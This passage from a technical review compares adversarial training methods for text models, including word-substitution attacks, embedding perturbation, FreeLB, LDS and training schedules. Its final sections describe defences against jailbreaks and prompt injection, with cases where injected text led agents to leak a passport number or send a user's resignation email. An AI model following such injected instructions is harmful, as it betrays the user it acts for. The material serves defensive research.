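| A2T-MLM | 76.6 → 61.7 | 37.7 → 33.2 | 47.1 → 42.5 | 77.9 → 76.7 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

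Training with A2T worked well against A2T itself. It also clearly helped against the other attacks on IMDB, but on MR and SNLI most of the changes were only a few points. Yoo and Qi stress that their two training methods lowered the success of the four outside attacks in all but five cases, but many of those reductions are too small to matter to a defender. Differences in which substitutions each attack allows probably explain part of the pattern. TextFooler accepts word similarities down to 0.5, so it can use many substitutes that A2T's threshold of 0.8 excluded from training.

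As in Si and colleagues' experiment, testing on stored examples made the model look more robust than it was. The A2T-trained model correctly labelled 94% of the IMDB TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary model, but a new TextFooler attack against the A2T-trained model still succeeded on 66% of reviews.

Training with A2T-MLM protected better than training with A2T against attacks that take their replacement words from BERT. On SNLI, it cut the A2T-MLM attack's success rate from 77.9% to 37.1%, while training with A2T had almost no effect. However, it also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text, from 90.3% to 87.9% on SNLI and from 85.4% to 83.8% on MR. With A2T, that accuracy rose slightly on the three review datasets and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI.

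Hauser and colleagues gained a sizeable part of the benefit without searching. For each batch, they used the gradient to find the 40% of words that mattered most and replaced each with a random neighbour whose similarity was above 0.5, favouring less similar ones. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 90% to 30% on short Yelp reviews and from 85% to 52% on news articles, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Their setup differs too much from Yoo and Qi's for a direct comparison, but a team with little compute could reasonably try this method first.

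### When a substitution changes the correct label

As with offline attacks, changing a text's wording may make its old label wrong. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a film-review sentence described its subject as "always watchable yet hardly memorable", and BERT rated it negative with 83.9% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", BERT rated the sentence positive with 99.8% confidence. This counts as a successful attack, but the new sentence reads as praise, so BERT's answer is reasonable.

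Adversarial training would now add "just memorable" to the data with the label "negative". BERT gives that label a probability of 0.002, so the loss is about 6.2, compared with 0.18 for the original sentence. The mislabelled copy therefore has a large effect on the parameters, and it wrongly teaches the model that replacing "hardly" with "just" makes no difference here. Altinisik and colleagues argue that such hard examples encourage overfitting, in which the model memorises them and does worse on new texts.

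How often an altered text no longer fits its original label depends on the attack and the task. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked people to rate the sentiment of altered IMDB reviews that had fooled a RoBERTa classifier. The ratings matched the original label for 93% of TextFooler's examples but only 82% of BAE's. Short texts seem more likely to change label, perhaps because a single word can determine it. In Li, Ma and colleagues' own check of BERT-Attack, human accuracy fell from 91% to 85% on IMDB, but from 90% to 70% on the shorter texts of MNLI. Labels may also change more often in texts where a word swap fools the model. Raters in *Double Perturbation* (2021) saw the same sentiment after a synonym swap in 85% of original texts, but in only 71% of texts constructed so that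 the swap would fool the model.

Hauser and colleagues were far more pessimistic, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They showed people single substitutions in a short stretch of text and asked whether the meaning was preserved. Raters at least somewhat agreed that it was for 24% of TextFooler's substitutions, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. An attack usually replaces several words, so the researchers multiplied these rates. If 24% of single substitutions are acceptable, only about 6% of pairs are. A classifier needs only the label to stay correct, which can happen even when the meaning changes. For example, a review can praise a film for different reasons after the change and still be positive, so the 96% figure is not the share of wrong labels.

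Wrong labels would explain why A2T-MLM lowered accuracy in Yoo and Qi's experiments and A2T did not. Yoo and Qi suspect that wrong labels also explain why, on IMDB, RoBERTa was harder to fool than BERT with A2T but easier to fool with A2T-MLM. If some of the altered reviews really had changed sentiment, RoBERTa, as the better model, would classify more of them by their new sentiment, and those correct answers would be counted as errors.

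Altinisik and colleagues, however, found that A2T lowered clean accuracy too, from 93.5% to 92.6% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 83.6% on MR. They attribute the drop to noisy labels but did not measure how many labels were wrong. They say they used Yoo and Qi's proposed settings, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Given these conflicting results, A2T may not improve clean accuracy.

### Filters that protect the label

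Morris and colleagues tested how much each filter restricts their stricter version of TextFooler by removing the filters one at a time. This version used a grammar checker and required a similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, the levels at which people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. With all the filters in place, the attack succeeded on 13.9% of IMDB reviews. The word filter appears to exclude by far the most candidates, since removing it raised the success rate to 87.1%, compared with 45.0% without the sentence filter and 15.0% without the grammar checker.

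A sentence-similarity filter is a poor substitute for a word filter. BAE requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936 but has no word filter, and its substitutions got the lowest ratings in Hauser and colleagues' study. Changing one word in a long text barely changes the sentence score, even if the new word means the opposite. Capping the number of replaced words also helps, because each replacement adds another chance of error. For methods that take candidates from BERT, removing antonyms is worth the small effort in sentiment tasks, although a dictionary won't catch a pair like "hardly" and "just".

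A2T's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 are stricter than TextFooler's word limit but looser than the values Morris and colleagues recommend. From 9,595 film-review sentences, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples, while a version using the recommended values produced only 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the training data and fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds. The first set lowered clean accuracy and the stricter set raised it slightly, but neither made the model significantly more robust. The first set was also about nine times as large, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by bad examples from the effect of adding so many.

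## Perturbing word embeddings during training

Embedding-space perturbation produces no new text, so it needs no filters for meaning or grammar. It assumes that the original label still applies. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, chose it partly because they doubted that anyone could build label-preserving word swaps without human checks, since a word's meaning depends on its context.

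### The original one-step method

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow introduced the idea with a recurrent network, an older kind of text classifier that processes one word at a time. For each training text, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings and moved the embeddings a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_{\mathcal{E}(x)}L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x),y)$$

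They then trained on the clean and the perturbed embeddings together, with equal weight.

During training, the embeddings could grow so long that a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ would hardly matter. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow therefore normalized the embeddings to have mean zero and variance one, weighting words by frequency. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues skipped this step when fine-tuning pretrained models.

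On IMDB, the method lowered the share of wrongly labelled reviews from 7.39% to 6.21%. Using random noise instead of the gradient lowered it only to 7.20%, so most of the improvement came from the direction of the perturbation.

### The PGD loop

On embeddings, PGD works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings $\mathcal{E}(x)$ of a training text.
2. Choose a small random perturbation $\delta_0$.
3. Run the model on $\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta_t$ and compute the gradient $g(\delta_t)$ of the loss with respect to the perturbation.
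4. Move the perturbation a distance $\alpha$ along that gradient, which raises the loss.
5. If the perturbation is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a set number of times.
7. Hold the perturbation fixed and update the model to lower the loss on the clean and perturbed embeddings.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues write steps 3 to 5 as

$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert_F\le\varepsilon}\left(\delta_t+\alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert_F}\right)$$

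$\Pi$ denotes the projection in step 5. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it measures the size of the perturbation over the whole text.

Suppose a text has one token with a two-number embedding, $\varepsilon=0.4$ and $\alpha=0.3$. The search starts at $\delta_0=(0.1,\,0)$, and the gradient is $(3,\,4)$. The gradient's length is 5, so the first step adds $0.3\times(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.18,\,0.24)$ and gives $(0.28,\,0.24)$, which has length 0.37 and needs no projection. If the gradient stays the same, the next step gives $(0.46,\,0.48)$, which has length 0.66. The projection multiplies this vector by $0.4/0.66$, which gives about $(0.28,\,0.29)$.

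### Radius, step size and number of steps

The radius $\varepsilon$ of the perturbation set limits how far an input may move while the model should still give the same answer. A radius from one paper may not suit another setup. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used values between 0.15 and 0.6 on eight language tasks, whereas Altinisik and colleagues used 0.003. Some methods also limit each token separately. With a limit of $\varepsilon$ per token, a 20-token text can move by up to $\sqrt{20}\,\varepsilon$, or about $4.5\,\varepsilon$, in total.

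The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the perturbation moves before the search recomputes the gradient. The search may end well short of the worst point if the steps are very small, but the gradient at the start of a very large step poorly predicts the loss at its end. Dividing the gradient by its length, as in the formula above, gives every step the same length before projection. Altinisik and colleagues instead multiply the raw gradient by the step size, so their steps are shorter where the loss is flatter.

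More steps make the search more thorough, but each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues used two or three. There is some evidence that a few are enough. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on image classifiers, the loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and runs from different random starts ended at similar losses. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues also found similar final losses from 100 random starts on RoBERTa, though they let those searches converge instead of stopping after two or three steps.

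More steps can lower accuracy if nothing limits the perturbation's radius. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested FreeLB++, which drops the projection. On SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences, going from 30 to 50 steps lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.0% and left accuracy under TextFooler at about 45.5%. They attribute this to the extra steps moving the perturbed points too far past the model's decision boundary, where its predicted label changes. Clean accuracy on IMDB stayed at 92.3%, so the effect depends on the task.

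### How FreeLB reuses the inner steps

A backward pass that computes the gradient with respect to the perturbation can also supply the gradient with respect to the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. Standard PGD discards these parameter gradients during the search. FreeLB, short for "Free Large-Batch", keeps them and updates the model once with their average over $K$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta_t,\,y)$$

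With $K=3$, standard PGD makes three passes to find a perturbation and a fourth to train on it, while FreeLB makes only three. FreeLB trains on the random start $\delta_0$ and the next two points, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, as if the batch were three times as large. The published algorithm also computes $\delta_3$, the last and usually most damaging point of the search, but never trains on it.

FreeAT, an earlier method for images, also reuses the gradients but updates the model after every step, so each perturbation comes from a gradient of the previous version of the model. FreeLB avoids this by holding the parameters fixed until the search is over.

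Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes a similar problem. If different parts are off at each step of a search, each step attacks a slightly different network. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the same parts off throughout a search. On CoLA, which tests how well a model judges whether sentences are grammatical, this raised RoBERTa's median score from 69.3 to 71.1, compared with 67.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

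### True labels or consistent predictions

Altinisik and colleagues sort embedding-space methods by two principles and pick a simple method to represent each. PGD-AT trains the model to give the true label at the perturbed point. Local distribution smoothness (LDS) trains it to give the same prediction at the clean and perturbed points, whatever that prediction is. If $f(\cdot)$ is the model's list of label probabilities and $D$ measures the difference between two such lists, the losses are

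$$\text{PGD-AT:}\quad L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x),y)+L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta,y)$$

$$\text{LDS:}\quad L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x),y)+D\big(f(\mathcal{E}(x)),\,f(\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta)\big)$$

In both methods, the search for $\delta$ maximises the second term.

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) defined this kind of smoothness using the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $D$, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.6. The second term is then $-\ln 0.6=0.51$ for PGD-AT and 0.23 for LDS. If the model instead gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 at both points, the second term rises to 1.20 for PGD-AT but falls to zero for LDS, which leaves only the ordinary loss on the clean text to correct the mistake.

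The random start is optional for PGD-AT but essential for LDS. At $\delta=0$ the two predictions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum, its gradient is zero, and a search that started there would never move.

LDS can use unlabelled text, because its second term doesn't contain $y$. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow added 50,000 unlabelled IMDB reviews and reached an error rate of 5.91%, compared with 6.21% for training on true labels alone. But on short film-review snippets, the smoothness penalty raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. They suspect that the penalty overwhelmed the loss on the labelled snippets, because they had only about 9,600 of those and nearly eight million unlabelled reviews. The penalty works only alongside a strong enough signal from labels, since a model that gives every text the same prediction is perfectly smooth.

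*SMART* (2019) brought this penalty to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still lists both approaches for current models, and describes smoothness penalties and similar regularisation as usually needing less computation but sometimes being weaker against targeted attacks. In Altinisik and colleagues' experiments, the two approaches took about the same time. Fine-tuning took 163 minutes with LDS and 158 with PGD-AT on IMDB, and 64 and 69 minutes respectively on MR.

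### A regression with one parameter

Altinisik and colleagues compare the two losses on the simplest possible model, $\hat{y}=\theta x$, which predicts a number instead of a label. With a fixed perturbation $\delta$ and squared error as the loss, a single data point gives

$$\theta_{\text{PGD-AT}}=\frac{2xy+y\delta}{x^2+(x+\delta)^2},\qquad \theta_{\text{LDS}}=\frac{xy}{x^2+\delta^2}$$

For the point $x=1$, $y=0.5$, ordinary least squares without perturbation gives $\theta=0.5$. With a perturbation of $+0.2$, PGD-AT gives $1.1/2.44=0.451$ and LDS gives $0.5/1.04=0.481$.

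| Perturbation | PGD-AT | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| $+0.2$ | 0.451 | 0.481 |
| $-0.2$ | 0.549 | 0.481 |
| Both, pooled in one loss | 0.490 | 0.481 |

PGD-AT requires the prediction at $x=1.2$ to be 0.5 as well, which lowers the slope. The same requirement at $x=0.8$ raises it. Combining both signs of the perturbation cancels most of these effects and gives a slope of $\theta=xy/(x^2+\delta^2/2)$, which is closer to 0.5 than the LDS result.

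LDS penalises the change in the prediction, $(\theta\delta)^2$, which is the same for both signs of $\delta$, so it always shrinks the slope towards zero. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues showed that for linear regression the smoothness penalty has the same form as an L2 penalty, a standard way to keep parameters small.

The fixed perturbation exaggerates PGD-AT's error. An adversary would choose $-0.2$ whenever the slope was below 0.5 and $+0.2$ whenever it was above. The table shows that each choice pushes the slope back towards 0.5, so the min-max solution for this data point is exactly 0.5. For LDS, the slope stays at 0.481 whichever sign the adversary chooses.

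Altinisik and colleagues also trained a single neuron 25 times on noisy data with a true slope of 0.5. The slopes learned with PGD-AT varied less between runs, while those learned with LDS were closer to the true slope when the noise was high. The researchers took the smaller variation as a sign that PGD-AT would be more robust on text, but the spread of a parameter over training runs doesn't measure how a trained model responds to an attack.

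The regression shows how the two losses affect a parameter, but little else about it applies to text. It has one input and one weight, with no vocabulary and no boundary between labels. A text classifier's output is also nonlinear in its input, so the direction and size of the effects could differ.

### Training on points between words

A perturbed embedding rarely matches any word, because word embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues regard this as the method's main drawback, because a developer can't read the perturbed input to see what caused the model's error.

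One method restricted each word's perturbation to the directions of its ten or so nearest neighbours, so that a developer can read the perturbation as a partial move towards other words. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (Barham and Feizi, 2019) used a similar restriction and also dropped the smallest perturbations, so that only a few words per text changed.

Training on unreadable points can still affect how the model treats real words. For a small radius, the loss at the worst perturbed point is approximately

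$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x)+\delta,y)\approx L(\theta,\mathcal{E}(x),y)+\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$$

Lowering this loss therefore also shortens the gradient $g$. If a synonym's embedding lies at distance $d$ from the original word's, swapping the two raises the loss by at most about $d\lVert g\rVert$. A shorter gradient lowers that limit for every substitute, including those no attack tried during training. However, both estimates assume the loss is linear, which is reasonable within a small ball, but a substitute may lie far outside it.

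Zhu, Cheng and colleagues call their embedding adversary "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can make changes that text does not allow, but it covers a text attack only if its perturbation radius is large enough to include the attacker's substitutes.

Adversarial training can also change which words have nearby embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow found that "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" after ordinary training, the sixth after training with random noise, and the 19th after adversarial training. A small perturbation to the embedding of "good" is then less likely to move it towards "bad".

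Fu and Wang provide the first theory of why embedding perturbations might protect against attacks on the input itself. They prove an upper limit on the error under such attacks that falls as the radius of the perturbations used in training grows. The proof covers linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, on regression tasks where the inputs are already numbers. It does not address the gaps between words in embedding space, and reducing the upper limit does not necessarily reduce the error itself.

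### Accuracy on unaltered text

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers. But in Altinisik and colleagues' experiments with text, PGD-AT raised clean accuracy from 93.5% to 93.8% on IMDB and from 85.3% to 86.6% on the shorter MR reviews. The model trained on MR with PGD-AT also labelled 88.2% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 87.1% after ordinary training. LDS raised accuracy on MR to 86.5%, but lowered it slightly on IMDB and cut the MR model's accuracy on Yelp to 81.8%.

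Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found larger gains on some small datasets. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by about 3.5 points on CoLA, which has 8,500 training examples, but by only 0.4 points on MNLI, which has 393,000. Embedding perturbation does not always help. When Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied PGD to BERT's embeddings in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.7% on IMDB but fell from 92.2% to 90.8% on SST-2.

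Altinisik and colleagues attribute the better accuracy to more specialised neurons. To test this, they trained models to label each word's part of speech. For each part of speech, they picked the five neurons most closely associated with it, listed the test words that activated those neurons most, and counted how many of those words were that part of speech.

| Part of speech | Ordinary BERT | LDS | PGD-AT |
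|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| Comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| Modal verb | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Third-person singular verb | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Adverb | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Verb ending in "-ing" | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

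In total, 33 of 71 words match for ordinary BERT, 40 of 76 for LDS and 48 of 73 for PGD-AT. But the counts are small, and not every kind of word improved. Past-tense verbs went from all matching to none under both methods, and adverbs matched less often under PGD-AT.

A second test predicted the part of speech from only the ten top-ranked neurons. Accuracy was 34.2% for ordinary BERT, 35.3% for PGD-AT and 38.6% for LDS. Altinisik and colleagues call the improvement significant, but PGD-AT gained only 1.1 points over ordinary BERT. It also scored lower than LDS, despite its higher clean accuracy on reviews.

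All of this evidence comes from one small version of BERT. The specialised neurons were also in models trained on parts of speech, whereas the gains in accuracy were on sentiment. Specialised neurons may accompany better accuracy, but these tests provide little evidence that the neurons cause it.

Another explanation is that embedding perturbation limits the damage fine-tuning does to what a model learned in pretraining. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2020) describes how a model's internal representations of text can degrade during fine-tuning, making it do worse on new examples. Its remedy, R3F, encourages smooth predictions without searching for the worst perturbation, and it outperformed SMART and FreeLB with less computation. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes SMART and FreeLB as implicitly addressing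 the same problem. If that is right, a team that only wants better clean accuracy may not need adversarial perturbations. The random-noise result of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow suggests otherwise, but they used a recurrent network and a different loss.

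## Deciding when to generate the examples

The families differ in both when they generate examples and where they apply the perturbation, so comparing two of them cannot show the effect of timing alone. Ivgi and Berant isolated that effect by keeping the set of possible synonym swaps fixed and drawing training examples from it on different schedules.

### One perturbation set, several schedules

They used the film-review sentences of SST-2, the full-length reviews of IMDB, and BoolQ, which contains 16,000 yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They fine-tuned BERT on the reviews and a large version of RoBERTa on BoolQ. A rewording could change at most 10% of a text's words. In BoolQ, only the passage could change, and any content words it shared with the question had to stay.

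They chose altered texts from this set in four ways:

- Offline random sampling adds 1, 4, 8 or 12 random rewordings of each text to the data before training, without running the model.
- Offline search attacks a trained model, adds one altered version of each text to the data and trains a new model.
- Online random sampling draws 1,000 random rewordings of a text during training and keeps the one that leaves the correct label with the lowest probability.
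- Online search fills half of each batch with clean texts and half with altered texts that a search finds against the current model.

The search was either TextFooler or a new algorithm, best-first search. Both could run the model up to 1,000 times per text during training.

### How best-first search works

A greedy search keeps every swap it makes. Best-first search keeps a list of the altered texts it has tried, sorted by the probability the model assigns to the correct label. At each step, it takes the text with the lowest probability, tries further swaps in it and adds the results to the list.

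In an example from Ivgi and Berant, the best first swap in a film review lowers the correct label's probability to 0.60 and the second-best to 0.65, but only the second-best leads to a text that the model misclassifies. Best-first search returns to the 0.65 text once every continuation of the 0.60 text has scored above 0.65.

An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so trying every swap would take about 350 model runs per step. The algorithm instead tries one random synonym in each position to find the most promising word, and then tries all of that word's synonyms. This takes about 100 runs per step, so a budget of 1,000 runs allows roughly ten steps instead of three.

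### Whether the labels survive

The comparison is useful only if the swaps rarely change the correct answer. To check this, 25 graduate students in language processing labelled original texts, random rewordings and rewordings found by best-first search. Two students labelled each text. On IMDB, their answers matched the recorded label for 98% of the originals, 98% of the random rewordings and 96% of the rewordings found by search. On SST-2, the figures were 97%, 96% and 94.4%.

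As described earlier, the drop was larger on BoolQ, so some answers counted as errors for a BoolQ model may be reasonable. This affects every schedule, since the final tests attack all the models with the same two searches.

### What each schedule achieved

The table gives robust accuracy (%) and the slowdown, which is how many times longer training took than ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Slowdown, IMDB | Slowdown, BoolQ |
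|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1 | 62.5 | 55.8 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 1 random sample, offline | 83.5 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 8 random samples, offline | 83.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 12 random samples, offline | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 11.5 | 13.2 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5 | 49.0 | 61.5 | 56.1 | 8.6 |
| Best-first search, offline | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
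| Random sampling, online | 84.9 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 249.3 | 280.4 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0 | 67.4 | 65.3 | 58.0 | 28.1 |
| Best-first search, online | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 270.7 | 215.9 |

The two TextFooler rows give the clearest evidence on when to generate the examples. On IMDB, generating them during training instead of before it raised robust accuracy from 49.0% to 67.4%, and the slowdown barely changed. With best-first search the gain was larger, from 54.3% to 78.9%, but training took four and a half times as long. The gains on BoolQ were smaller, about four points with TextFooler and six with best-first search.

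Some of this may be due to the number of variants rather than the timing. Online search makes a new altered text in each of the three epochs, whereas offline search makes only one for the whole run.

Ivgi and Berant ran most settings three times, but they ran the search-based methods on IMDB and the online methods on BoolQ only once because training took so long. In the repeated IMDB runs the standard deviation was at most 2.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the large gaps on that dataset. Chance could explain some of the differences on SST-2, where all the methods scored within about three points of each other.

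### Why random samples can beat offline search

Offline best-first search slowed IMDB training by a factor of 60 and reached 54.3%. Using eight random samples per text slowed it by a factor of 8 and reached 60.9%, while using four reached 57.0%.

The number of samples explains much of this. One example found by search helps more than one random sample. On BoolQ, a single example per text gave 62.3% when it came from best-first search and 52.2% when it was random. But random samples can be created without running the model, so it is practical to use several per text, and several variants cover more of the perturbation set than one does.

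Offline search also targets the weaknesses of a model that the trainer then discards, and Si and colleagues' experiment showed that another model may have different weaknesses. Results on IMDB suggest the same problem. Training on TextFooler's stored examples raised accuracy under a new TextFooler attack from 70.2% to 77.5%, but lowered accuracy under random swaps from 73.1% to 67.7%. Random samples do not target any model's weaknesses, so they cannot become outdated when the model changes.

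Wrong labels may contribute too, since the texts found by search matched their recorded labels less often than the random rewordings did.

Offline best-first search scored slightly higher than even twelve random samples on SST-2, and higher than eight on BoolQ. Ivgi and Berant nevertheless call the common practice of offline search misguided, and for longer texts the difference in training time supports them. On BoolQ, twelve random samples gave 63.0% with about a fifth of the slowdown of offline best-first search.

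### What the cost of online search buys

A training run that normally takes an hour takes more than eleven days when slowed by a factor of 271. On IMDB, this slower training gave 18 points more robust accuracy than using eight random samples, and clean accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.2%.

One of the attacks in the final tests was best-first search, which might favour a model trained on it. Ivgi and Berant therefore also tried a genetic attack, which repeatedly combines and mutates a population of altered texts. None of the models had trained on this attack. Accuracy under it on IMDB was 54.1% after ordinary training, 64.1% after training with offline best-first search and 81.9% after training with online best-first search. The protection extended to another search algorithm, although all the attacks used the same set of synonym swaps.

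The extra time that online search takes is hard to justify for short texts, where a dozen random samples already cover much of the perturbation set. On SST-2, online best-first search scored only 1.1 points higher than twelve random samples and took more than three times as long.

FreeLB also generates its perturbations online, but it applies them to embeddings, so its results reflect where the perturbations are applied as well as when they are generated. On IMDB, it scored 1.6 points higher than using eight random samples, with less than a quarter of the slowdown. On BoolQ, it scored 55.8%, lower than using four random samples (58.4%, with a slowdown of 5.1) or eight (61.3%).

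### Stored and fresh examples for chat models

*MIXAT* (2025) tested when to generate the examples for chat models. Its method, MixAT, trains a model to refuse harmful requests by perturbing the embeddings of those requests and their paraphrases. MixAT normally generates these examples during training, but a static version generated all of them on the original model before training.

The test measured the at-least-one success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of a set of attacks succeeds. Compared with the normal version, the static version, which makes the examples in advance, doubled this rate on Zephyr-7B from 12.5% to 25% and raised it on Llama3-8B from 25% to 52.5%. The detailed results differ slightly, with 15% instead of 12.5% for the normal version on Zephyr and 55% instead of 52.5% for the static version on Llama.

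The test used only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The increase was about five requests on Zephyr and about eleven on Llama. The researchers trained the normal version on Zephyr with three random seeds and the rate was 12.5% each time, so an unlucky seed is a less likely explanation.

The embedding perturbations are probably what went out of date, because they are computed from the gradient of the model being trained. The paraphrases don't depend on that gradient, since a separate language model writes them.

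The static version did have one advantage on Llama3-8B, answering 56% of the harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, compared with 40% for the normal version. The stored examples may have changed the model less, leaving it less cautious and easier to attack.

Stored texts can work much better, as *SecPO* found for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in emails, web pages or other material that a model reads for its user. In the online run, an attacking model proposed eight injections for each training example in each of 30 rounds. A judging model scored the results, and the attacker used the scores to improve its next proposals. Training then used the best injection found for each example. This took 240 attempts for each of 19,157 examples, or about 4.6 million in total. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 graphics processors.

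The researchers saved the injections and used them to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which took 7 hours on 8 processors. Three kinds of fresh attack then succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for the same model trained with an earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign. The new training also used a different loss function, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the stored examples alone. But the Qwen model did about as well as the smaller Llama model trained online, against which the attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on average.

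These stored examples may have remained effective because they came from an online run. The search attacked the Llama model throughout its training, including after it had become hard to fool, whereas Ivgi and Berant's offline examples all came from attacks on an undefended model.

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini online to follow higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's, when a user's message or a tool's output conflicts with them. At each training step, an attacking model has a fixed number of tries to write a conflicting message, test it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revise it. The attacking model does not learn, but its messages still become harder to resist because it tests them against GPT-5-Mini as GPT-5-Mini improves.

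Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When Guo and colleagues paid people to attack the models and refine their attempts, the attackers succeeded on 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2%. These results show that online generation is practical for a commercial model, but without an offline version for comparison, they don't show how much the timing contributed.

### Repeated rounds

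Between the two extremes, a developer can alternate attack and training in rounds:

1. Attack the current model and collect the attacks that succeed.
2. Pair each attack with the response the model should have given.
3. Train the model on these pairs together with ordinary data.
4. Attack the new model and start the next round with whatever succeeds.

If $A_r$ is the set of attacks found against the model $\theta_r$, and the developer keeps the attacks from earlier rounds, the next model $\theta_{r+1}$ trains on

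$$D\cup A_0\cup A_1\cup\dots\cup A_r$$

where $D$ is the ordinary data. A single round is offline augmentation, and a round for every update would be online training. A2T, which makes new examples before each epoch, lies in between. Adversarial Tuning, a method that *MIXAT* describes, saves time differently: it computes candidate attack suffixes in advance and refines only some of them.

Generating examples in rounds suits developers whose attacks are too slow to run at every training step. It also lets them add attacks written by people or seen in use before they release the next model.

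Google DeepMind uses this approach for its Gemini models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions. To prepare training data for Gemini 2.5, the team used three attacks to find effective injections and another method to generate many thousands more from them. They obtained the correct responses by adding a warning to the prompt and keeping only replies that carried out the user's request and ignored the injected one.

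On 1,799 prompts with injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded far more often. For example, TAP, a search in which a language model proposes and refines injections, found one that leaked a passport number through a calendar tool 94.6% of the time.

The calendar tool was absent from the training data, but that cannot fully explain the result, because the 1,799 prompts also involved only tools absent from that data. With an email tool that the training did cover, new TAP attacks had a 53.6% success rate, down from 99.8% on Gemini 2.0. One round of training helped, but enough attacks still succeeded to provide examples for another round. Shi and colleagues say they are continuing to improve the training for later models.

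OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar loop for an agent that operates a web browser. The attacking model, unlike the one Guo and colleagues used, is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards successful attacks. Before choosing an injection, it can test it in a simulator and read a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

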